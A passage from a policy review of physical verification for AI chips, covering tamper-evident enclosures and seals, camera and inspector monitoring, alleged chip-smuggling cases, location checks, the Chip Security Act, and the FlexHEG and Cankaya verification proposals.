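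Another suggestion is to permanently damage the chip with a surge of voltage, using a circuit that designers could add to existing chip models. The chip could instead include antifuses, tiny connections that form permanently under high voltage and can leave it unable to run, but its maker would have to plan for them from the start.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk listed by BSides Las Vegas, proposes using small explosive charges to destroy a GPU when someone tampers with it. The speaker's team tried several arrangements on Nvidia P100s, an older data-centre GPU. Four of the eight tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and the other three had little or no clear effect. The talk calls the method reliable when the charges are arranged correctly, but eight tests are too few to establish that. Few data-centre operators are likely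 to accept explosives in their servers, and the tests required government permits and licensed staff. The design also still lacks a tamper sensor to set off the charge.

### Heat, repair and false alarms

The IBM card handles cryptographic work and gives off little heat compared with an AI accelerator. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, all of which must escape through the enclosure. If the protective layer sits between the chip and the cooling plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure surrounds the cooling plate too, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. A liquid-cooled enclosure could keep its own coolant sealed inside and pass the heat to a second loop outside.

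Repairs are easier to plan for in small enclosures. Suppose each accelerator has a 5% chance of needing repair in a given year. An enclosure with eight accelerators would have a 34% chance of needing at least one repair (1 − 0.95⁸), while one with 72, the number in some Nvidia racks, would have a more than 97% chance (1 − 0.95⁷²). Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around each chip, but opening one gives an attacker access to more accelerators.

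Operators could install spare accelerators and leave faulty ones in place. Petrie and Aarne expect this to work better in Nvidia's racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grids, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others. Inspectors would need rules for supervising any unavoidable repairs so that nobody could use them as cover for tampering.

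If a tamper-evident seal gives a false alarm, the inspector has to look more closely, and the alarm might lead to an unfounded accusation. A false alarm is much worse if it makes the enclosure destroy the chip. With one false alarm per 1,000 enclosures a year, an operator with 100,000 individually enclosed accelerators would lose 100 of them a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors that can each trigger the response, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one, but every additional sensor is another possible source of false alarms.

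One guess is that operators would tolerate added costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. An enclosure that destroys many healthy accelerators or makes routine repairs impossible could cost more than the lower limits allow, even if it is cheap to build.

### How seals fail

A seal protects only the route it covers. An attacker might get in by another route, remove the seal without damaging it or replace it with an imitation. Someone could also tamper with the item before the inspector seals it, or change the enrolment picture afterwards.

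The inspector can address these weaknesses by checking the item immediately before sealing it, covering every practical way in, and using a random pattern in a material that breaks when someone lifts it. Screening for clones, as in the 2016 experiment, makes imitation harder. A published hash of the enrolment pictures would reveal any later change to them, just as a hash of TSMC's chip list would for the list.

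Petrie and Aarne recommend combining several kinds of seal and sensor with cameras. They note that attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War seals, but argue that opening a large share of a data centre's accelerators without detection would be much harder. If inspectors checked every enclosure, someone with a 95% chance of opening one without leaving a trace would have only a 0.6% chance of doing the same to 100 (0.95¹⁰⁰). This calculation assumes that each attempt is independent, but an attacker who discovers a design flaw could use it on every enclosure. An attacker who wants a single signing key may need to open only one.

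Independent red-team tests could find such flaws before an agreement relies on the seals. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to AI accelerators would take two to ten person-years, and they want outside attackers to test the result. They think governments can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against state-level attackers as an open problem.

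## Cameras and inspectors where chips are stored and used

Seals and enclosures protect individual accelerators. Inspectors also have to watch the room and the doors to know that nobody has carried accelerators into or out of the building. Arms control inspectors have combined cameras, seals and visits for decades, and several recent proposals would do the same for AI hardware.

### How nuclear and missile inspectors work

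The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Its inspectors can't measure everything on every visit, so they aim for what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. After measuring an item once, they keep an unbroken record that it has stayed in place and that nobody has opened it.

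When workers load spent reactor fuel into a cask, for example, an inspector confirms the contents and then seals the lid. Cameras photograph the storage hall until the next visit, when the inspector examines the seal and reviews the pictures. If the seal is intact and the pictures don't show anyone moving the cask, the original measurement still holds. If a camera has failed or a seal has broken, the record has a gap, and the inspector may have to measure the fuel again. Because remeasuring spent fuel is so difficult, the agency often uses two devices that work in different ways, so that a single fault or trick can't defeat both.

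A dishonest operator might tamper with the camera itself, so the agency's newer cameras sit in tamper-evident containers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald also describe a system that combines cameras with laser scanners to form an invisible boundary around an item. Someone who fed the camera a false picture would also have to defeat the laser scanners.

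Inspectors can also monitor an exit instead of an item. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors used this method, called portal monitoring, to count the mobile missiles a factory produced. A fence forced all vehicles to leave through one gate, where inspectors examined any that were large enough to hold a missile. They didn't need to see the production line, so the factory could keep its methods secret.

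Accelerators would be harder than missiles to stop at a gate because an H100 module fits in a backpack. Guards would have to search people and small parcels as well as trucks. But one missing module matters far less than one missing missile, and removing thousands of modules would take a truck or many trips.

#### Inspection clauses in past treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared such arrangements after a workshop run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, using the centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from a permanent organisation 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from a permanent organisation 47.4% of the time. These organisations used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals,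 eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

The researchers conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup, but their data offer only limited support for this. With 99 mechanisms, a rate of 4.9% means four cases at most, so one or two treaties could change the ratios a lot. The researchers also counted how often treaties used remote monitoring, not how often it caught a violation. And inspectors monitored the Votkinsk site continuously for years without a permanent organisation supporting them.

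### Checking exported chips

Avellar and Grunewald consider the narrower task of confirming that AI chips exported from the United States are still where they should be. They look for methods that could be ready in about a year. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that BIS accredit independent auditors to share the work. No such accreditation system exists yet.

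Before a visit, the company would send the inspectors its export licence, a list of its chips with serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and delivery logs, and the names of the employees who would meet them. On site, the inspectors would count the chips and read the serial numbers of a random sample. They would photograph the equipment, with the time and location attached to each picture, and take screenshots of the matching inventory records. BIS would keep the results in a central database.

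A count is useful only if the inspector has a reliable number to compare it with. BIS knows how many chips a company has received over the years, but not how many it should have now. Avellar and Grunewald point to a group of approved data centres that had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a BIS rule has since abolished the approval scheme from 19 November 2026. The same rule requires licences for many more exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other countries, so BIS could perhaps bring back the logs as a licence condition.

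#### Inspection by video

Visits take a lot of staff time, so the paper offers two cheaper options. In the first, fixed cameras send live pictures from the data centre to the auditor. The main danger is that software could replace the real picture with a generated one in real time. Avellar and Grunewald want several safeguards against this:

- The camera attaches the time and its location to the footage.
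- A certificate in the camera's hardware identifies the device.
- Each camera is in view of at least one other, so that anyone who covers or moves it appears on film.
- The auditor controls the encrypted video link and asks staff to do unexpected things during the session.

They would prefer cameras like those of the IAEA, but these are not on the market. They think a commercial surveillance camera that can turn and zoom, the Axis Q6078-E, could be suitable. Its documentation confirms that it has digital certificates and a trusted platform module, a small chip that protects cryptographic keys. They could not confirm that it attaches the time or its location to the footage, so both features would need testing before an inspector relied on the camera. A location taken from GPS would be weak evidence anyway, because GPS signals are easy to fake. As with any signed image, the certificates also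 would not help if the camera were filming a staged scene.

The second option suits sites where fixed cameras aren't practical. An employee walks through the data centre with a camera while the auditor gives directions, such as to show a particular rack, open a server or hold up a code. These requests prevent the owner from passing off a recording as live video, and they make live video harder to fake. The weakness of this option is that the owner's staff hold the camera and the auditor can't touch or test anything.

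#### Asking for chips back

An auditor could also choose serial numbers at random and order the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and return them. If an owner had diverted 10% of its chips, 29 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one that had been diverted (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95).

The disruption should be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. But the deadline has to be tight, because a well-prepared smuggler might get a chip back within two days, given that a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. Embassy staff would also need training to spot a cheaper chip with a false serial number.

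Avellar and Grunewald rate visits and return requests as highly effective, and both kinds of video inspection as moderately effective. That ranking seems right, because visits and return requests let the inspector handle the chip. A visit deserves the higher rating only if the inspector handles it.

### Cameras that watch the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is a paper by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. It examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance when either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries declare their data centres and let inspectors count the chips. Cameras would then keep the count valid until the next visit.

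Data centres already have security cameras, but the inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the chips to show that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. Removed chips could end up in a secret data centre, while added chips would give a declared site more computing power than its government had admitted to. Modification includes opening a chip's enclosure or changing the cables that connect one group of chips to another.

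Scher and Thiergart also estimate how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to design and introduce.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips and checking their identities | High | Under 1 year |
| Fences and gates under joint monitoring | High | Under 2 years |
| Tamper-evident measures, including video surveillance and seals | High | 1–5 years |
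| Location checks based on response time | High | 2–4 years |

A "high" rating means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle to building the measure, though it could still be easy to cheat. They assume that governments want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted action after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have little confidence in most of the estimates.

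The gate estimate seems reasonable because fences, searches and cameras are familiar technology and START offers a precedent. Scher and Thiergart think existing data-centre security would probably be enough if both sides could monitor it. The politics may be harder, since a government would have to let a rival's inspectors watch some of its most valuable computers.

### What smugglers have done

Recent US smuggling cases give some idea of how well these checks would work against people with a strong motive to cheat. Most of the details below are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

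#### Dummy servers

The case most relevant to inspectors involves servers made by Supermicro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A shipping company allegedly repacked many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The three people charged include a co-founder of Supermicro. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) notes that Supermicro is not a defendant.

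For an audit by Supermicro's compliance team in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's warehouse with non-working replica servers from a stock of thousands. They allegedly reused some of these replicas, and used the hair dryer and serial-number stickers, for a Department of Commerce inspection that Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

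Prosecutors allege that the defendants tried to pass the Commerce inspection, but the press release does not give the result of that inspection or of the earlier audit. The defendants allegedly decided to reuse the dummies, which suggests that the audit had not exposed them.

Both inspections were vulnerable because the inspectors expected boxed goods in a warehouse. Opening a few randomly chosen servers and switching them on would have exposed the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether equipment works, examining labels for signs of removal and checking the identity of everyone who attends. They also suggest using serial numbers only as a first screen, then verifying a running chip's identity with its cryptographic key.

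A request to return randomly chosen chips would also have exposed the fraud, since the real chips were allegedly in China. A camera might have caught it earlier. Surveillance cameras recorded two men preparing the dummies, and prosecutors have published the pictures. An inspector with access to that footage before the visit could have called off the inspection and started an investigation. Footage from the day of delivery onwards would have shown the real servers leaving.

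#### New labels and front companies

In the other cases, the alleged deception came before anyone could inspect a data centre. Operation Gatekeeper, the investigation that uncovered the false "SANDKYAN" labels, concerned GPUs being shipped out of the United States. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says the shipping papers allegedly described the GPUs as generic computer parts. One defendant also allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled goods for a logistics company in Hong Kong, and agreed to tell them not to mention that the goods were going to China. Those inspectors were working for the buyers' side, and an inspection protects only the party that controls it.

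In a separate part of the investigation, a Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others used false paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

Fortune (2025) reported that a group allegedly bought GPUs through a front company, Janford, which prosecutors say never took part in a real-estate transaction. Two shipments totaling 400 Nvidia A100s reached China. Officers stopped two others, which included ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. In a 2026 case, the Justice Department alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies to order servers they meant to send to China.

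| Case | Alleged deception | Check it targeted | Check likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | Dummies with serial-number stickers | Counting boxes and reading labels | Switching on a random sample, or asking for chips back |
| Operation Gatekeeper | False labels and shipping papers | Customs and export paperwork | Opening boxes before export and reading the chips' electronic IDs |
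| Janford | A front company as buyer | The seller's check on its customer | Investigating the buyer's business before the sale |
| Thai companies | False names for the buyers | The seller's check on its customer | Confirming the order with the named company, then visiting the site |

Only the Supermicro case involved a staged inspection, so these cases suggest that smugglers rarely face inspections, not that inspections usually fail. The sample is also biased, because it leaves out any scheme that investigators never uncovered. None of the cases required the skill or money that Scher and Thiergart expect from a hostile government.

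### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks need no inspector on site. A server in a known place measures how long a chip takes to return a signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 km from the server.

Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal can travel at most 1,500 km and back in 10 milliseconds. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within that time can't be in Hong Kong. A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or its owner may have sent the signal by a roundabout route.

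Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could also speed up the reply with a private fibre link, which is usually faster than the public internet. This would deceive a verifier who assumed normal internet speeds, but not one who used the physical limit on signal speed. Anyone who took control of the server could also falsify the times.

They estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years rather than about one, partly because they doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from a government.

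A location check works only when a chip is running and online. It could not have located the servers in the Supermicro case while they were supposedly in boxes, although $2.5 billion worth of servers that never came online should have raised questions. The check is therefore a good complement to cameras. It can cover thousands of running chips every day, and an inspector can then visit the sites whose chips respond slowly or not at all.

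#### The bill in Congress

The Chip Security Act would require some check of this kind for advanced chips exported from the United States. House members introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. The Senate has since put it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the measure with lawmakers but not endorsed it. The act was still pending on 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) listed it among several chip measures that could pass as part of the defence bill.

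The committee's text would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic audits or stock checks at the buyer's site would qualify, so the mechanism need not be inside the chip. Location checks based on response time would also qualify. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also accepted certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips. Depending on what the Secretary chooses, the bill could lead to more physical inspections, electronic checks or little more than extra paperwork.

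In the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move or replace the evidence, so she wants visits to be random or at very short notice. She has no legal training, but the Supermicro case supports her argument, because the defendants allegedly prepared the dummies before the inspection.

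The industry disagrees about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its own work on location checks makes Foster's account believable.

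Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on the same interview, notes that the bill would help officials find diverted chips but not switch them off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require each advanced chip to confirm its licence before going online.

### What a camera cannot show

A camera in a data centre records racks, cables and server cases. If it has filmed an accelerator without interruption since an inspector examined the device, the footage can show that nobody has swapped it. Like a seal, the footage can't show what circuit is inside, so any mistake in the original inspection goes uncorrected.

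Cameras also can't show what the chips are computing. In Iraq in the 1990s, UN inspectors used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile engine test stands. That worked because an engine test is easy to see, but a server training a dangerous model looks the same as one analysing medical scans. Measuring the server's power consumption reveals a little more, but Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise training as ordinary use, for example by running it 20% slower.

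Under one proposal, inspectors could divide the accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a very slow link to the outside. The groups could still answer users' text questions, but they couldn't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would use cameras and visits to check that nobody had added a cable. However, the link might be too slow for legitimate work with images or video, and cameras would not show a change in the network equipment's settings.

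The largest gap in monitoring by cameras and inspectors is undeclared sites. In the 1980s the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme elsewhere. It has since begun to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole, using many kinds of information.

A secret data centre could be just as hard to find. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, so a site with 5,000 would need about 6.5 megawatts. Roughly 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, and a smaller one would attract little attention. Satellites can detect large buildings and waste heat, but they can't easily tell AI chips from other computers.

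Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory. If production records are complete, inspectors can use them to identify any chip that never appears at a declared site. The records wouldn't show where the chip went, so investigators would also need informants. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would create incentives for people to report illegal exports to BIS, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

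## How proposals for AI agreements use physical inspection

Three proposals describe in detail how rival governments could check each other's AI chips. FlexHEG would seal every accelerator in an enclosure with a small processor that monitors it. Naci Cankaya's system would record the data entering and leaving the servers and treat the accelerators as black boxes. Baker and colleagues would combine up to six kinds of verification. All three are design analyses, and none reports a test of the complete system against an attacker, so their conclusions depend on assumptions about cheaters and inspectors.

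All three have inspectors examine random samples, since nobody could take every device apart.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose an owner has altered a fraction f of its chips, and an inspector picks n of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of being an untouched chip, so the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the owner has altered 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the owner has altered only 0.1%, the same sample has a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). The size of the fleet barely affects these probabilities as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample.

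These figures assume that the inspection detects every altered chip in the sample. If it detects only a share d of them, f × d replaces f in the formula. The table shows the effect on a sample of 300.

| Share of chips altered | Inspection recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 3% |

In the table, every miss is due to chance, so a larger sample can make up for it. But if the owner chooses a change that the method can't show at all, such as a rerouted wire when inspectors use infrared imaging, d is zero and no sample is large enough. Sampling also can't find chips missing from the inspectors' list.

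False alarms add up in the same way. An inspection that wrongly flags 1% of untouched chips has a 95% chance of raising at least one alarm in a sample of 300, even if the owner has tampered with none of them.

Cutting open 300 H100s from a fleet of 100,000 would destroy $9 million worth of chips, or 0.3% of the fleet's value, at the price of $30,000 each that Baker and colleagues use. Time is a bigger problem than cost. To reduce it, they suggest scanning only the parts that handle security, or using many electron beams at once. A laboratory could also strip each of up to 100 copies of a chip down to a different layer and scan them all at the same time.

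That last method works well only if every copy has the same alteration, as happens when someone edits the masks. If an attacker has instead altered one layer in 1% of the chips, and the laboratory looks at one layer in 100 on each of the 300 chips, its chance of finding the change falls to about 3%.

Agreements differ in how small a fraction of a fleet inspectors need to catch. In a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, 0.1% is 100, far fewer than the thousands that Baker and colleagues consider large-scale use. But one altered chip may be enough to leak a signing key.

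### Deterring a cheater who has to stay hidden

A 26% chance of detection may be enough to prevent cheating. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. A covert adversary wants to break the rules but also wants to avoid getting caught, so cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

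To deter cheating with a 26% chance of detection, the loss from being caught has to be about four times the gain. Repeated inspections raise the chance of finding at least one altered chip to 70% within a year, if the altered chips stay in place and inspectors draw a new sample of 300 every three months (1 − 0.74⁴ ≈ 0.70).

The proposals can settle for tamper evidence instead of perfect protection. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could open a large number of devices without detection. Cankaya doubts that anyone will be able to guarantee soon, "if ever", that a highly capable attacker can't tamper with hardware. But tamper evidence deters only those who fear discovery, so stopping a government that has decided to break the agreement openly would take an enclosure that disables the chip.

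The gain from cheating could also be very large. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) summarises a simple game-theory model of when an agreement would hold. In the model, inspectors detect a violation early enough to keep the cheater's chance of winning an AI race at or below 75%. The agreement is then stable if governments see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development and value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

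As a rough calculation, if defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, compared with 1 for keeping the agreement. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% would be tempted to cheat unless detection cut its chance of winning to about 67%. The model's result therefore depends on how likely governments think catastrophe is, as well as on how good the inspections are.

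Deterrence also weakens if a cheater can explain away the evidence. Cankaya points out that inspectors can't tell from a failed check alone whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Accepting every excuse makes cheating safer, but the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. He wants the parties to measure the usual rate of false alarms in advance and agree on steps for investigating alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the computing cluster and finally partial penalties.

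### FlexHEG

Reports commissioned by ARIA, a British research funding agency, describe a design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). Its two main parts are a "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure that protects both that processor and the accelerator.

In the most robust version, all data and instructions for the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read. The processor also controls the encryption keys that accelerators need to communicate with one another, so it can identify which of them are working together. It can then sign a statement that, for example, a training run used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the model or the exact amount. An agreement could require only these statements, or it could also have the processor block forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the accelerator could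 stop working unless its owner installs an update about every three months, and that several governments would have to approve any change to the rules.

Inspectors would have to verify that the processor matches its published design, that no data can bypass it and that nobody has opened the enclosure. To check the processor, Petrie and Aarne propose comparing scans of randomly chosen chips with the open design. Another option is to use FPGAs, whose regular structure may be easier to check. The owner can also load different configurations that do the same job, which makes it harder to plan a trojan in advance. A third option is to install three processors from different manufacturers and take a vote among their outputs, although one compromised processor might then be able to disrupt the accelerator.

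Petrie and colleagues add that inspectors would watch the factories that make these parts, and that laboratories would take samples apart to compare them with the design documents. This plan is reasonable for a small, simple chip. But Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 multiprocessors on a Blackwell accelerator. If computing power is proportional to transistor count, this would take about a billion transistors (208 billion / 192). A processor of that size would be much harder to inspect than a chip that only stores keys and signs messages.

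If an inspection misses a backdoor in a guarantee processor, the processor's signed statements can't be trusted. Each processor also shares an encryption key with all the processors it sends data to, so an attacker who broke into one could read or fake messages from every processor whose key it held. Petrie and Aarne suggest extra signatures to limit the faking.

The proposals also acknowledge that scans may not catch a subtle weakness planted by a government that helps design the system. For example, the government could propose an enclosure that a particular kind of laser can defeat. Because the flaw would be in the design, outside experts would have to find it by studying and attacking the design.

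The reports set 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment. Building the parts into new accelerators would take too long, since Petrie and Aarne estimate that such accelerators would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development. The reports therefore favour parts that technicians can add to existing servers, such as a new network card, even though an attacker could disconnect these more easily.

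### Cankaya's system

Cankaya, who also proposed the public commitment to TSMC's records, works at MIRI. His paper is a working draft that he published to invite corrections. It assumes that a government and all its companies may collude to hide forbidden work, and that the government checking them may try to steal their models and data. The system would work like this:

1. A splitter copies the traffic on the optical cable that connects a group of servers to the outside. A device called a network tap hashes the copy.
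2. Both sides receive the hashes, but only the Prover keeps the data.
3. The Verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The Prover must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers on its own site.
4. At least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, rerun the recorded work and check whether it followed the rules.
5. The clusters release a result only if they agree. A disagreement leads to an investigation.

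Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The Verifier could rig the tap to leak secrets, but another splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The Prover calculates the same hashes from its own records, so it would notice any extra data. The Verifier might still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light, so the Prover's equipment converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and sends it on at a different time. The Verifier's device then receives a copy of the forwarded signal to check that the Prover hasn't altered the hashes.

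The clusters could rerun the work on ordinary AI accelerators, even untrusted ones. A small trusted computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the Prover's claimed result, so a rigged accelerator can't just return the expected answer.

Both sides inspect the optical splitters, one-way links, cables and enclosures, and don't have to see transistors. The simplest splitter is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. If a part needs destructive testing, technicians can swap it out and send it to a laboratory at short notice. Guards and sensors monitor the building all the time, including for radio or sound signals that could carry data out. Cankaya treats any processor that the relying party didn't make in its own country as untrusted, even after an inspection.

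The inspections have to show that all traffic between the servers and the outside passes through a tap, and that the shared optical parts contain no hidden electronics. An overlooked cable could let the Prover do unrecorded work, and the Verifier could steal secrets through a transmitter that the Prover fails to find. The isolated clusters need the strictest protection because they handle models and customer data, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter there. They might fill only three racks, though, which would make them easier to guard than a whole data centre.

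The architecture is a convincing way around the difficulty of inspecting modern silicon, but much of the engineering remains untested. Nobody has yet built a fixed-circuit version of the device that removes hidden signals from network traffic. Cankaya leaves the secure installation of the system for later work. Monitoring training is harder than monitoring a model that answers users, because training can move huge amounts of data between groups of accelerators. The taps would have to handle much faster links or surround a much larger group. The system covers only known data centres, so inspectors would still need a way to find secret ones.

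### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think any one method might fail, so they propose six layers that could each, in principle, verify compliance alone. Three rely on technology and three on people.

| Layer | What physical inspection must prove | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips match their design and nobody has tampered with them | Signed reports may be false, and fixing the flaw may require new chips |
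| Network taps | The taps match the agreed design and no relevant traffic bypasses them | The owner can hide work, or the taps can leak secrets |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | The sensors are accurate and cover all the declared chips | The owner can disguise undeclared work |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence (three layers) | Nothing | These layers still work, but a small, loyal group may keep the secret |

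The first layer would require the most work from inspectors. They would have to compare the physical layout with the claimed layout, then show that this layout produces the claimed circuit. They could do the second step by rerunning the design software, but this can take 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern chip and may not produce the same layout twice. If the security features had a flaw that software couldn't fix, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore consider taps and sensors better for monitoring existing accelerators.

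Several layers are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each had a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³). But taps and sensors both need seals, cameras and inspectors to keep them in place. An owner who got past the seals might defeat both, so the real chance would be lower.

The human layers depend less on equipment and can also protect it. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that changing the masks of an existing chip normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Many people at the manufacturer would know about the change and could report it. Developing a major AI model also involves many people, and technical reports name from 287 contributors for GPT-4 to 1,254 for Gemini. Fewer people may be involved in the future, because AI systems could take over some of this work.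 A government could also limit a violation to a few people it had vetted and kept under surveillance.

### Whether rivals could trust the same chip

Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to building complex processors that two rival governments would both trust. He argues that an attacker can hide a trojan in a chip's doping, and that even a simple network device needs a sophisticated processor to turn light into data. Securing the supply chain for such processors takes years, even when only one government has to trust them.

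Cankaya also cites the history of nuclear arms control. A device that measures a warhead to confirm that it is genuine can also reveal its design, so researchers tried to build electronics that would keep the design secret and that both sides could trust. By his account, they worked on this for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

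Petrie and colleagues don't expect complete trust at the start. They imagine experts from both sides reviewing each design decision and investigating any that lacked a good explanation, with the next generation correcting the flaws they found. Until then, whistleblowers, espionage and inspections would make it risky to exploit a flaw. The guarantee processor would also be simpler than an accelerator.

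This reply is a good argument for using an imperfect chip, but it doesn't outweigh the nuclear precedent. The guarantee processor would be far more complex than the chips that, according to Cankaya, arms control researchers managed to build. Also, in the best public test of methods for finding planted changes, three of ten went undetected on a 28 nm chip. If a treaty had to begin soon, it would be safer to assume that rivals won't trust a shared processor.

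A weakness of Cankaya's alternative is that each side needs a processor it can trust, and he counts only those it made domestically. Countries without a chip industry would have to rely on foreign ones. Even a country with suitable factories might struggle to meet his goal of deployment within weeks or months if it first needed years to secure its supply chain. He expects to keep the trusted part very small, possibly a custom FPGA, which should help.

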